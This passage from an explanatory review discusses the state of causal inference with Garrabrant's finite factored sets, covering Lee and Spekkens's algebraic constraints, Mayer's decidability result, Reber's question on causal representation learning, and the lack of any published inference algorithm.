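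Inferring the arrow from the equation requires assuming that the true model is one of the three. If ν is a hidden common cause, with B = ν and A = ν ⊕ λ, the distribution is the same as for the first structure. B comes before A in structural time in both cases.

Lee and Spekkens's general method derives equations and inequalities that the observed distribution must satisfy, rather than looking for independences. They write the four observed probabilities as polynomials in the probabilities of the hidden bits, then eliminate the hidden bits' probabilities with a Groebner basis, a standard tool for rewriting systems of polynomial equations. The constraints follow from this elimination together with the requirement that every probability lie between 0 and 1.

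Such conditions can be informative when there are no independences to find. Suppose we toss two independent coins and observe only the number of heads, which we can encode as A for "two heads" and B for "at least one". There are just three possible observations, too few for any two non-constant variables to be independent if all three occur. But if the coins show heads with probabilities a and b, then

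P(1)² − 4 · P(0) · P(2) = (a − b)²,

which can't be negative. If 0, 1 and 2 heads are equally common, the left side is −⅓, so the data can't have come from counting the heads of two independent coins. Garrabrant's proposal to infer factors without independences would need information like this. He expected that an observation map chosen at random would usually leave no independences beyond trivial ones if it merged many outcomes.

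Hidden variables cause the same difficulty here as for factored spaces. Lee and Spekkens proved that binary hidden variables are enough to represent every class of models with the same observable distributions, but they did not establish how many are needed. Their catalogue covers models with up to four hidden variables, and they had evidence but no proof that adding more would give no new classes.

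### Where Garrabrant's problems stand

Garrabrant left open whether a computer can always decide if a given database implies that one variable comes before another. A search through ever larger models can refute this order by finding a single model that fits the database but in which the order fails. Without a bound on the size of the models, the search can't confirm the order. Garrabrant's proofs for the two-bit and three-bit examples do confirm an order, but he had no general procedure for finding such proofs.

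Mayer's proof that a computer can always decide is in his bachelor's thesis, *Causality with Deterministic Relationships* (2023). It doesn't seem to have appeared anywhere else, so probably few people have checked it.

Decidability doesn't make inference practical. In January 2023, David Reber asked in *Using Finite Factored Sets for Causal Representation Learning?* whether anyone was working on an algorithm that could discover dozens or hundreds of causal variables from data. Causal representation learning tries to find high-level variables in raw data such as images, instead of starting from a given list. Reber hoped to learn objects and physics from video, or to identify concepts inside a language model. He also asked whether researchers could apply lessons from the theory to existing methods.

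Mayer replied that he was writing up decidability and would probably turn to efficient inference next. He expected to publish his results in a month or so, perhaps under the name "Logical Time Theory". In a further reply, he said he also wanted a theorem, like the law of large numbers for averages, showing that enough data points bring us close to the right answer even if the underlying model is infinite. He didn't address Reber's question about existing methods.

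None of Mayer's posts since then is about efficient inference. *A Theory of Structural Independence* still lists causal discovery as further work, and Mayer calls his own example a toy.

Garrabrant's third hope was to start from raw data. The framework removes one obstacle, because it can treat a function of the pixels in an image, such as the position of an object, as a variable, which is the motivating example in Garrabrant and colleagues' paper. But we can't estimate the probability of each observation if we never see the same one twice, and a black-and-white image of 8 by 8 pixels has 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion, possible values. Any workable method would have to consider only some of the derived variables, and somebody would have to choose which, much as somebody has to choose the nodes of a graph.

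Real data may also come through a filter that hides some outcomes. For example, if we see two coins only when they match, they look perfectly dependent. Garrabrant suggested letting the observation map be undefined for the hidden outcomes, which would allow more models and so justify fewer conclusions.

Web and preprint searches up to October 2026 found no algorithm for inferring factored spaces. Mayer's paper cites the other December 2024 paper, but the searches found no other citations of either. They may have missed some work, particularly unpublished code. GreaterWrong's list of posts on finite factored sets includes no software announcements either. Mayer's bibliography lists the paper on factored space models as submitted to the *Journal of Causal Inference*, and the IT University of Copenhagen still listed it as a preprint in April 2026.
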